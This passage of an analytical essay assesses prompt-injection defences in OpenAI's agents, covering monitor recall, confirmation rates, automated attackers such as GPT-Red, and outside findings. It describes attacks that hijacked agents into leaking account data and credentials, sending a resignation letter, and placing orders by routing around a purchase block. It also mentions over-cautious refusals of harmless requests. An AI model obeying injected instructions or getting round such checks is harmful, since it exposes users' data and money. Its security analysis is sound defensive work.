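Other researchers' defences have the same weakness. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed attacks with attackers who watch how a defence responds and revise their text. Several defences with low failure rates on the fixed attacks failed up to half the time against the adaptive attackers. Similarly, OpenAI updated Atlas in December 2025 after its automated red-teaming found a new class of attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that a trained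 attacker succeeded against nearly every model up to GPT-5.5, although OpenAI's latest models had scored close to the maximum on the common tests.

### The monitor and the limits on red-teamers

The model's own resistance was only one of Operator's defences. OpenAI called the prompt injection monitor the "primary layer of defense" and kept it unchanged for the o3 version.

OpenAI tested the monitor on 77 injection attempts from its red-teaming sessions. It caught 76 of them, or 99 percent, and the one it missed had not worked on Operator. The 95 percent Wilson interval for that rate is about 93 to 99.8 percent, so even on attacks like these the monitor might miss as many as one in fourteen.

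OpenAI also reported that new discoveries in a single red-teaming session led it to raise the monitor's recall from 79 to 99 percent in one day. Such a quick repair is valuable, especially for a product already in use. If both figures refer to the 77 attempts, the monitor missed 16 before the update and one after it. But the 99 percent would then measure recall on attacks OpenAI had just updated the monitor to catch, so the 79 percent is probably a better guide to how it would do against new kinds of attack.

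The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, about one in 300. Even at this low rate, false alarms could outnumber real ones because most screens are harmless. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the monitor would catch about 99 of 100 attacks in a million screens and raise about 3,360 false alarms, so only one alarm in 35 would be real. The user must choose whether to continue after each alarm, and users who have seen many false ones may stop taking them seriously. OpenAI did not publish how users responded.

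The monitor's test also had the same limits as the red-teaming it was based on. Besides steering the outside testers away from harmful tasks, OpenAI told its own staff to step in before the model could do any real-world harm. These rules were sensible, since a test shouldn't harm real people. But, as OpenAI acknowledged, they may have hidden the worst cases, because they kept testers away from some of the situations where a successful attack would do the most damage.

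### Mistakes and confirmations

An agent can also cause harm with no attacker involved. OpenAI measured how often this happens by running Operator's model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the requests it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which a user could undo within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. In those cases, the model emailed the wrong person, ordered the wrong item for a food delivery, put the wrong date on a medication reminder, and twice wrongly removed labels from a large number of emails.

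This test is closer to ordinary use than the injection test because OpenAI chose typical tasks rather than ones an older model had failed. But with only 100 tasks, the interval for the five worse errors runs from about 2 to 11 percent, and an unusual kind of mistake could easily not appear at all. In separate tests of dangerous capabilities, Operator read long strings such as Bitcoin wallet addresses off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, so it often misread them, an error that could be very costly in a payment.

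OpenAI's main remedy was confirmations, which it said reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90 percent. It did not explain how it got this figure. If the reduction applied equally to the five worse errors, about one would remain in every 200 tasks. Few users would notice errors at that rate, but a million tasks would produce about 5,000 of them.

The figure must also rest on the assumption that users catch the mistakes the agent shows them. OpenAI directly measured confirmation recall, which is how often the agent asks for approval when an action needs it. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, Operator's average recall was 92 percent. This test doesn't measure whether a user in a hurry would notice that the email on the screen is going to the wrong colleague.

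The o3 version scored 94 percent on the same tasks, and ChatGPT agent later scored 91 percent. These scores do not seem directly comparable. When OpenAI published ChatGPT agent's score, it listed the first Operator at 90.8 percent and the o3 version at 92.1, both lower than it had originally reported, and did not explain the change. On the newer figures, ChatGPT agent was about one point behind the o3 version, rather than three, and level with the first Operator. OpenAI added that 91 percent understated the true rate because the test had wrongly counted many confirmations as missing.

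The results were better for the actions that matter most. ChatGPT agent paused for the user's approval before 100 percent of financial transactions and changes to permissions, such as who may edit a shared document, and before 99.9 percent of high-stakes communications. The o3 version of Operator had also paused before every financial transaction in its test. The three publications' most reassuring results for the shoe buyer are those for financial transactions.

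How reassuring a perfect score is depends on the number of cases, which OpenAI did not give. When an agent passes all n cases, the lower end of the Wilson interval is n/(n + z²). The 607 tasks in the Operator test averaged about 30 per category, and a perfect score on 30 cases is compatible with a true pass rate as low as 89 percent. With 1,000 cases, the lower end would be 99.6 percent. The score of 99.9 percent for communications suggests that the July test was fairly large, because a single failure lowers a score by as little as a tenth of a point only when there are many hundreds of trials. Some of the other perfect scores come from far fewer cases. ChatGPT agent passed eight of eight manual tests for sharing sensitive data by mistake, which is compatible with failing nearly a third of the time.

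OpenAI has since improved the confirmation test, and reported in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 asked before 100 percent of financial transactions and 94 percent of actions in general. The tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but for more than a year and across several models, OpenAI's agents have almost always asked before paying and have skipped perhaps one in fifteen of the less critical requests for approval.

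### More tools, mixed scores

ChatGPT agent could do more than Operator, so comparing their test scores helps show whether safety kept pace with permissions. OpenAI published these scores, and a higher score is always better.

| Test | Operator, first version | Operator, o3 version | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores irrelevant instructions on web pages | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Does not leak data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
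| Does not fetch private data and leak it | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Asks for confirmation when it should | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

ChatGPT agent was the best of the three at ignoring instructions unrelated to its task. It did worse than the o3 Operator when an attacker tried to steal data, especially when the agent had to find the data first, which OpenAI calls active data exfiltration. For example, a web page might tell the agent to open the user's inbox and copy out a code. These attacks succeeded a quarter of the time against the o3 Operator and a third of the time against ChatGPT agent.

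It also refused fewer of the high-stakes financial tasks that OpenAI wanted it to refuse, such as transferring money between accounts. OpenAI gave no reason, but the agent may have become less cautious in general. OpenAI had deliberately made the first Operator over-cautious, and it refused far more harmless requests than an ordinary chatbot. The o3 version cut these refusals from 30 to 13 percent but still refused every illicit activity and prohibited financial task in OpenAI's tests, so making an agent less cautious does not necessarily make it less safe.

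These differences may partly be noise, and OpenAI published neither the number of cases nor error bars for these tests. If each model was tested on its own random sample, the drop from 75 to 67 percent would be statistically significant only with roughly 245 or more cases per model. The drop in refusals, from 98 to 89 percent, would need only about 56. OpenAI calculated error bars for the tests of dangerous capabilities in the same document, but warned that they could be too narrow for very small datasets.

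ChatGPT agent did better than the first Operator on all three injection tests, about as well on confirmations, and worse only on financial refusals, so it was not simply less safe than Operator. But the scores do not show safety improving as permissions widened, either. OpenAI gave the agent access to more private data, although the agent was worse than the model it was replacing at resisting attempts to fetch and leak such data.

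The comparison also tested the agents in a visual web browser, the one tool they shared. ChatGPT agent's only other injection score was 99.5 percent on artificial examples in a text-based browser. OpenAI published no injection score for the new permissions, which were the terminal and the connectors to services such as Google Drive. For the terminal, it relied on restricting network access. Premise 4 requires evidence that the record carries over from the narrow permission to the wider one, but most of these scores came from the part of the product that had changed least.

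Operator's low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities were no reason to expect low scores from ChatGPT agent, which has a terminal. OpenAI rated Operator a low risk for acting autonomously, for example by acquiring computing power or money for itself. In one test, Operator never found a password-like key in a computer's files, while GPT-4o, the model it was built on, succeeded in 32 percent of attempts when it worked in text. Operator set up a Bitcoin wallet in 10 percent of attempts and GPT-4o in 86 percent. OpenAI attributed Operator's failures largely to its having to read everything from images and type into an on-screen editor, a handicap that an agent with a terminal does not have.

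### Testing the whole system

OpenAI notes that ChatGPT agent's injection evaluations "test only the model's behavior", not the monitors, confirmations, watch mode and other defences around it. An attack that fools the model a third of the time in these evaluations should succeed less often against the actual product, because one of those defences may stop it.

It is hard to work out from the separate scores how much less often attacks succeed against the model and the monitor together. Suppose the model obeys 33 percent of attacks and the monitor misses 20 percent. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, 6.6 percent of attacks get past both. If every attack that the monitor misses also fools the model, 20 percent get through, and if the monitor misses only attacks that the model ignores, none do. A carefully disguised instruction might well fool both. Measuring the true rate requires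 attacking the complete product, with every defence switched on, and counting how often attacks leak private data or move money.

OpenAI did a little of this for Operator when it checked that the monitor caught the one worrying scenario left among the 31. Anthropic published a fuller example in November 2025 for its browser agent, Claude for Chrome. An automated attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts at each test environment. Without safeguards, 8.0 percent of attacks on the model, Opus 4.5, succeeded. The rate was 7.6 percent with the safeguards from the agent's first release and 1.4 percent with improved ones. The first safeguards stopped very few attacks that the model would not have resisted by itself, and a list of the product's defences would not have shown this.

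A test of the whole system can still go out of date. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that the company retired its first test after none of the attacks succeeded against its newer models. Anthropic then collected stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Opus 4.5 failed against these 17.6 percent of the time by itself and 16.7 percent with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. Anthropic had also changed the model's settings and the grading method, so these figures are not strictly comparable with the 1.4 percent, but much of the protection seems to have been specific to the older attacks. With newer safeguards, no attacks succeeded against most of its recent models, and 0.3 percent succeeded against Fable 5.

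Anthropic gave these defences as its reason for releasing the agent to all paying customers, and at the same time let the agent act without asking for approval each time. The test included the automatic check that replaced the user's approval. The test is much closer to what premise 4 requires than a score for the model alone, because the attacks targeted the agent with its new permission.

Testing the whole system also doesn't establish what attack success rate is low enough. When Anthropic first tested its browser agent, safeguards cut the rate from 23.6 to 11.2 percent. Willison called 11.2 percent "still a catastrophic failure rate", and Anthropic considered even 1 percent a meaningful risk. At that rate, an attacker who sent the same email to 100,000 people with agents would succeed against about 1,000 of them.

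## Automated attackers and falling attack success rates

A fixed test, such as Operator's 31 scenarios, becomes less useful once developers have trained their models against the attacks in it. OpenAI therefore also trains models to find new attacks, and it has reported much lower attack success rates for models hardened against those attacks. A low rate can mean that the agent resists attacks well or that the attacker was weak, so it is hard to interpret without some idea of the attacker's strength.

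### How a model learns to attack an agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an early version of the method. OpenAI gives a language model a goal, such as getting the browser agent to send an email its user never asked for. The model writes a candidate injection and submits it to a simulator, which returns a record of how the agent would reason and act on reading it. The model then revises the attack and tries again several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI trains the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it if that version works and so makes it more likely to use similar methods next time.

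OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that beat it, so it learns to ignore them and stick to the user's request. OpenAI also uses the records to improve the monitoring and other safeguards around the model.

OpenAI lets the automated attacker read the agent's private reasoning, which the company hides from users. OpenAI hopes that this advantage and its computing power will let it find weaknesses before criminals do.

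### The resignation letter

With its December 2025 update to Atlas, OpenAI published an example of an attack that its automated attacker had found. The attacker plants an email in the user's inbox, and the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent reads the email, treats the instructions in it as the user's own and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply. This was a demonstration, and OpenAI did not report that anyone had lost a job because of the attack.

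According to OpenAI, the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps, and it used strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. Atlas had been on the market for two months by then, and the thousands of hours of red-teaming that OpenAI cited at its launch had missed attacks that a better search could find.

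OpenAI sent the newly trained model to all Atlas users but did not publish an attack success rate from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much remained to fix. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advised users to keep the agent signed out where they can, read confirmation requests carefully and avoid very broad instructions. If OpenAI is right, a developer who wants to widen a permission can't wait for the attack success rate to reach zero.

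### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a much larger attacker. OpenAI trained it with roughly as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. The attacker and several defending models learned at the same time, a method called self-play.

In a training round, the defender might be asked to buy running shoes while the attacker is allowed to edit one product review. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits the best one. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, for example by altering a part of the page that a real outsider could not control. The defender then shops with the edited review in place. The attacker earns a reward if the defender obeys the review, and the defender earns one if it ignores the review and buys the shoes. If ignoring the review were enough, the defender could learn to resist attacks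 by doing nothing.

When OpenAI used only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. With a varied group of defenders, it learned to look for the particular weaknesses of each.

OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on scenarios and goals that were not part of its training. The tests used OpenAI's copy of an arena from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), and the target was GPT-5.1, a model from 2025. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human red-teamers.

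GPT-Red also succeeded against a live agent called Vendy, built by Andon Labs, which runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of Vendy and then attacked the real one by posing as an administrator. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting Vendy to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. The system's fixed minimum price of 50 cents held, but it was far too low to prevent a loss. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and wrote that new safeguards were being tested.

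An attack developed in simulation worked on Vendy, a deployed agent. Vendy had permission to change prices and cancel orders, so the attacker only had to persuade it.

### What a failed search proves

The gap between 84 and 13 percent suggests that the human testers' failures were weak evidence that GPT-5.1 was secure. Suppose GPT-Red broke every scenario that the humans broke. Out of 100 scenarios, 84 were then breakable, and the humans broke 13 of them. Of the 87 they failed to break, 71 were breakable. A scenario picked at random therefore had an 84 percent chance of being breakable before the humans tried it, and still had an 82 percent chance (71 in 87) after they failed.

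A report that testers found few holes is therefore weak evidence when those testers would have missed most of the holes. The calculation does not apply to every team of human testers. OpenAI cautions that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it does not try. The comparison also involved only one older model and one set of scenarios.

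Much of the gap seems to come from the chance to practise. OpenAI gave the same job to GPT-5.5, an ordinary model without GPT-Red's special training. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without testing it, it did about as well as the humans. It did much better when it could try drafts on the target and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still. The result of a red-teaming exercise therefore depends heavily on how many attempts the testers get and how much of the agent's response they can see, which a count of testers or hours doesn't show.

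An automated attacker can also stop finding new attacks while others still exist. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red try to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios, running each attacker three times. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red succeeded on harder ones. A developer who had only GPT-5.5 might have concluded from the plateau that the remaining scenarios were safe.

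People found weaknesses in dots that the automated attacker, an internal version of GPT-Red, had missed. OpenAI gave the attacker the dots' confirmation policy and descriptions of their tools, but it attacked only by email.

Its 2,638 failed attempts with refined emails are also weaker evidence than 2,638 independent attempts would be, because they came from 100 chains in which the attacker kept improving one email. If the attempts were independent, the Wilson interval for the success rate would reach up to about 0.15 percent. But a persistent attacker cares whether a whole chain succeeds, and with no successes in 100 chains, the interval reaches 3.7 percent. The result is still good news for dots, but it doesn't rule out a persistent attacker occasionally succeeding.

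Developers who search harder may also publish worse-looking numbers. VentureBeat compared what four companies disclosed in spring 2026. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 had one injection score, 96.3 percent resistance to known attacks through connectors. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in four settings, and its professional red-teamers succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts against the browser agent without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. The two companies' tests measured different things, so OpenAI's score can't be compared directly with the 31.5 percent failure rate, even though it looks better.

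### The rates for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a class of attacks that imitate the target model's reasoning. OpenAI reports that these attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red's direct attacks on Sol succeeded 0.05 percent of the time.

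In a direct attack, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. A shopper might try to talk a shop's agent into an unauthorised discount. Indirect attacks, in which the hostile text comes from a website, an email or a file, are a greater risk to people who use an agent to buy shoes. OpenAI added results for indirect attacks to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 3 August, and they were worse than those for direct attacks. TechRepublic gives the average success rates as 3.77 percent for Sol, 3.32 percent for Terra and 2.94 percent for Luna, the three models in the family. Sol's rate was about 75 times as high as for direct attacks.

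The August rates can't be compared directly with the 84 percent figure. The 84 percent is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found at least one attack that worked on GPT-5.1. The August rates are the share of all attempts that succeeded, so every failed draft lowers them. A model could have a rate of 3.77 percent per attempt and still have a weakness in most scenarios.

The next flagship model did much better on the same measure. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect attacks, so 0.21 percent succeeded. That is about one-eighteenth of the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come out eight weeks earlier. Direct attacks on Astra succeeded 0.01 percent of the time.

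The gain did not fully carry over to OpenAI's cheaper models. OpenAI published further results on 7 October in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a result equivalent to a 2.87 percent success rate for indirect attacks. If the test was the same, GPT-6 Sol was nearly 14 times as vulnerable as Astra and only slightly less vulnerable than its predecessor. Evidence about an agent running on Astra, as dots do, would therefore not apply to the same agent running on a cheaper model.

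### From one attempt to many

An attack success rate per attempt is not a user's risk. The user's risk depends on how many attacks the agent meets, and an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the probability p that a single attempt succeeds is 0.0377. The chance that 18 attempts all fail is 0.9623¹⁸, or about 0.50, so the attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

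| Model | Success per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Chance of a success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 18 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 21 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 23 | 95% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | 24 | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 330 | 19% |

If an agent shopping for its user met one such attack a month, the chance that at least one had succeeded would reach 50% after a year and a half with GPT-5.6 Sol and after more than 27 years with Astra. An always-on agent that met one every day would reach 50% in under three weeks with Sol and in about eleven months with Astra. Giving an agent more to read can therefore cancel out the benefit of a lower attack success rate.

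The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this calculation. Suppose the 3.77 percent arose because attacks always succeed in about four scenarios in a hundred and never succeed in the rest. More attempts would then not raise the success rate. Measured results lie between this extreme and independence. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, relays benchmark results in which attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time on one attempt and 20.0 percent of the time within 15. Independence would predict about 38 percent. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards, succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on one attempt and 78.6 percent of the time within 200. Independent attempts would have passed 99 percent within about 25.

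So the table probably overstates how quickly repeated attacks of a fixed kind succeed. But it could understate the danger from an attacker who learns from each failure, since later attempts would be better. The average in OpenAI's test already includes some of this learning, because GPT-Red revises its attacks as it goes.

The calculation also doesn't account for safeguards elsewhere in the product. OpenAI ran its July paper's version of this test without system-level safeguards and noted that real attackers would succeed less often. Few criminals have an automated attacker as strong as GPT-Red, and none can read the agent's private reasoning, as OpenAI's attackers sometimes can. As TechRepublic notes, the percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

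To estimate the risk to users from the attack success rate, OpenAI would need to know how many hostile messages its agents read, how well crafted those messages are, and how often the other defences fail against attacks that get past the model. It has not published these figures for any of its agents. Until it does, the rates are most useful for comparing models that faced the same attacker.

### How much of the fall is progress

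There is good evidence that the training did more than teach models to recognise old attacks. OpenAI kept some kinds of test out of GPT-5.6's training, including all coding-agent tests. It also trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. The model's resistance rose on all of these held-out tests during training, reaching final scores between just over 50 percent and 89 percent. The attacks were unusually strong, and some grading errors prevent any model from scoring perfectly.

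OpenAI also checked that the model had not become safer by becoming less useful. It measured general abilities and tested for needless refusals, and found no loss of usefulness.

Outside tests support part of the improvement. Gray Swan, the security company that runs the competition, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks collected in early 2026. OpenAI reports an estimated attack success rate of 8.5 percent within 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a reduction by a factor of about three, whereas OpenAI's own test had shown a factor of 18 and a success rate of 0.21 percent for Astra. The two tests count attempts differently, so the factors are not directly comparable, but the Gray Swan result is less reassuring.

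The earlier improvement, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, looks weaker in figures from outside OpenAI. OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol its most robust model to date, but in the figures that Schneier relays, Sol failed within 15 attempts 20.0 percent of the time, compared with 20.8 percent for GPT-5.5. Terra failed 30.4 percent of the time and Luna 43.9 percent. OpenAI's August results had the three in the reverse order, with Luna's rate the lowest. A model's rank apparently can depend on which attacker it faces, so results from a single attacker are weak grounds for calling one model safer than another.

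One likely reason is that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red and then tested it against GPT-Red. GPT-Red could still revise its attacks during the test, but it had been trained on models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 had since been trained on its attacks. In real use, criminals can adapt last, because they can study an agent after its release and choose their methods accordingly.

OpenAI used a good check on this problem for jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk a model into giving forbidden help. A separate attacker, which had supplied none of the training data, wrote half of the test prompts. OpenAI described no such check for its own injection test of Astra. Gray Swan's test partly makes up for this, but its attacks dated from April or earlier and Astra came out in September. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from another developer, lists later rounds of the competition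 in June, July and August. Dziemian and colleagues also gave each developer the attack data for its own models after the first round. If Gray Swan did so again in 2026, OpenAI could have trained Astra on some of the attacks in the test.

OpenAI's older benchmarks are now saturated, meaning that its models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. On known attacks through connectors, OpenAI lists Sol, Terra and GPT-5.5 at 100 percent and Luna at 99.9 percent. In April it had listed GPT-5.5 at 96.3 percent. OpenAI says in general that its comparisons use recent versions of older models, so a later update may have raised the score. In July, the models' scores still differed on a harder set of known attacks, on search and on calls to other software, with 42 percent resistance for GPT-5.1 and 91 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI dropped both tests as saturated in September.

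Retiring a test that every model passes is sensible, but it makes results harder to compare over time. No single measure covers both Operator in January 2025 and dots in September 2026, so anyone comparing them has to piece the trend together from tests with different attackers and different units. The trend is probably real, since nearly every test shows a change in the same direction, but its size is uncertain.

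New models do not improve on every kind of resistance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse in its November models and adjusted their refusals in response. Jailbreaks are a different problem from injections, but this is still a reason to test each new model rather than assume it resists attacks as well as the last one. OpenAI has also found that scaling up its automated attackers uncovers new threats that break existing models.

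After some 6,000 attempts failed to defeat an email agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that AI labs' training does seem to make prompt injection much harder. He still would not recommend deploying an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because those failures do not guarantee that the next attacker will fail. By that standard, falling attack success rates could justify letting an agent order shoes well before letting it send a bank transfer.

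## What outside testers found after release

Once OpenAI releases an agent, anyone with a subscription can attack it, and OpenAI no longer sets the rules. Independent researchers, security firms and a US government agency have demonstrated working attacks on at least five of its agent products. Almost none of these attacks is known to have harmed a real user. The possible exception is an attack on ChatGPT's memory and connectors, for which one summary mentions data theft without giving details. (Fortune (2026) reports that agents seemingly built by OpenAI took unauthorised actions on other people's websites, but those were not outside attacks on a released product.)

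### Private data from Operator and Deep Research

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, paid $200 for a month of Operator and published his results in February 2025. *ChatGPT Operator*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes what could happen when a user asked the agent to look into a problem report on GitHub, a code-sharing site where strangers can post. Instructions in the report sent Operator to another site where the user was signed in. The agent then copied private details from the account page and sent them to Rehberger's server. The attack worked on several sites and leaked details from test accounts, including an email address, a home address and a phone number.

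When Rehberger tried to make Operator change account settings, it asked for confirmation every time but one. The data theft succeeded because it used steps that rarely triggered a confirmation. OpenAI's confirmation recall score could not have revealed this gap because it covered only actions that OpenAI had already decided needed approval. The system card's 23 percent susceptibility figure implied that some injections would succeed, but a reader who trusted the monitor's 99 percent figure would have expected few to get past it.

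Rehberger's early attempts set off the monitor. He waited a few days and tried refined versions, which often worked. OpenAI had once updated the monitor within a day after its own red-teamers found new attacks, but alarms from an outside user's account apparently did not prompt the same response. The attack stopped working after he sent OpenAI the details.

Deep Research, which OpenAI launched in the same month, spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail. The security company Radware found that a single hostile email could make Deep Research send an employee's name and address from the inbox to an attacker. The user only had to ask for research on the day's mail. Radware's *ShadowLeak* claims a 100 percent success rate in repeated tests, whereas OpenAI later reported 50 percent for one version of the email and one request. Neither company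 said how many times it ran the test. Radware had several versions of the email, which may explain part of the difference.

The ChatGPT agent system card, published a month after Radware's report, contained a fairly good prediction of this kind of failure, though it covered a different product. In OpenAI's tests, attacks that told ChatGPT agent to fetch private data and leak it succeeded a third of the time.

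OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) describes another attack that Radware found later. It used ChatGPT's memory and connectors and could give an attacker lasting access. OpenAI patched the vulnerability in December 2025. The OECD summary, which is AI-generated, says data theft had already occurred by then but gives no details. OpenAI had anticipated some of this danger, since it had launched ChatGPT agent with memory switched off.

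### Government testers and ChatGPT agent

CAISI, the US government centre that had tested Claude against new injections, got early access to ChatGPT agent and kept attacking it after its release in July 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the centre found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain circumstances, these would have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

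At first CAISI thought ChatGPT agent's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this judgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's account attributes it to CAISI.) Then the testers combined the flaws with a prompt injection, and the attack worked about half the time. They used the agent itself to help find the flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of hearing about them.

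OpenAI's published scores could not have predicted this attack because they measured how the model responded to hostile text, and much of the attack relied on ordinary software flaws. The earlier search had been diligent, and VentureBeat reports that a red team found seven exploits before release. Aurascape (2025), a security firm, announced another flaw in the temporary workspace where the agent runs code. The flaw could have let users get around safeguards but did not affect customer data, and OpenAI had patched it by the time of the announcement.

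OpenAI later launched dots with known vulnerabilities because the conditions for exploiting them seemed hard enough to meet. CAISI's experts had at first made a similar judgement about flaws they found themselves, and changed their minds only when they tried combining those flaws with something else.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked with OpenAI on a different problem, the safeguards that stop users from getting help with biological weapons. It filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports from May 2025 onwards. OpenAI gave it prototypes, access to the monitor's reasoning and an exemption from account bans. By the end, a broadly effective attack required sophisticated techniques, and developing it set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user. This is good evidence that repeated outside testing strengthened the product. But the threat of a ban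 doesn't deter someone who hides instructions in an email to a ChatGPT user, because that attacker doesn't need an OpenAI account.

### Attacks on Atlas

Users posted attacks on Atlas within days of its launch in October 2025. One showed that a web page could secretly change what the user would paste next, according to Fortune (2025). In another, text on a page made the browser output "Trust No AI". Futurism's *Agent Grift* notes that journalists at *The Register* reproduced this harmless trick, so the evidence for it did not come only from a security firm. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, pointed to systems for quickly detecting and blocking attack campaigns, and to a mode in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts.

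LayerX, which sells browser security, reported a more serious attack to OpenAI nine days after the launch. Its researchers built a web page with a puzzle game that drew the agent into a fiction where the usual rules did not apply. The agent then copied login credentials from the user's GitHub account and handed them over as a move in the game. LayerX tried the attack on six AI browsers and browser plugins, including Atlas and Anthropic's Claude extension, and it worked on all six. The credentials were in a harmless test file, and LayerX gave no success rate.

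The findings became public on 24 June 2026. According to LayerX, as reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026), OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and three smaller companies never answered.

In August 2026 Zenity, another security firm, published the most damaging attacks. In Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*, a user asks Atlas to do something ordinary, such as sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X, and a stranger's comment under the post diverts the agent. In one demonstration Atlas sent phishing messages to everyone in the user's WhatsApp contacts. In the other it filled an Amazon basket, changed the delivery address to the attacker's and got the order placed on the user's card.

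The Amazon case resembles the shoe example. It also shows a limit of OpenAI's most reassuring test result, in which ChatGPT agent paused before every financial transaction. Atlas also stopped at the final purchase button every time, because of a fixed restriction that Zenity could not break in days of trying. But Atlas got the order placed by asking Amazon's own shopping assistant to do it. A test that checked only whether the agent pressed the button would have recorded a pass.

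OpenAI published no scores for Atlas at launch to compare with these findings. It had warned that attacks would get through, and the resignation letter example in its December 2025 post showed the same kind of diversion from a harmless request. That post also announced a newly hardened model, and Zenity reported its attacks 20 days later. Even so, Zenity called Atlas the most hardened browser of its kind it had tested. A crude attack page that worked on Perplexity's browser failed immediately on Atlas.

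### Flaws around the model

Employees build Workspace Agents by describing what they want, and can connect them to services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive. Zenity Labs found that one click on a link prepared by an attacker could create an agent in an employee's account that followed the attacker's instructions. The agent used services the employee had already connected, checked email for new instructions every five minutes, and had its approval requests switched off.

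Confirmations protect users only if an attacker cannot turn them off, and measuring how often an agent asks for confirmation does not test whether an attacker can. Zenity told OpenAI about a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, reports that OpenAI had detected no abuse.

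*ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described another such flaw in September. In October the security company Parameter Labs showed that attackers could use a shared ChatGPT link to steal the private data of a signed-in user who opened it, or to act on that user's behalf. Willison (2026) reports in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* that OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid a $5,000 reward, which he thought a bit low for something so serious.

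In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported that crafted content could get past Lockdown Mode's restrictions and leak chats. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI patched the flaw. The fixed controls that Willison had praised in Lockdown Mode are software and can still have bugs, though a company can usually fix a bug more completely than it can fix a model's susceptibility to manipulation.

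### A competition with 1.8 million attacks

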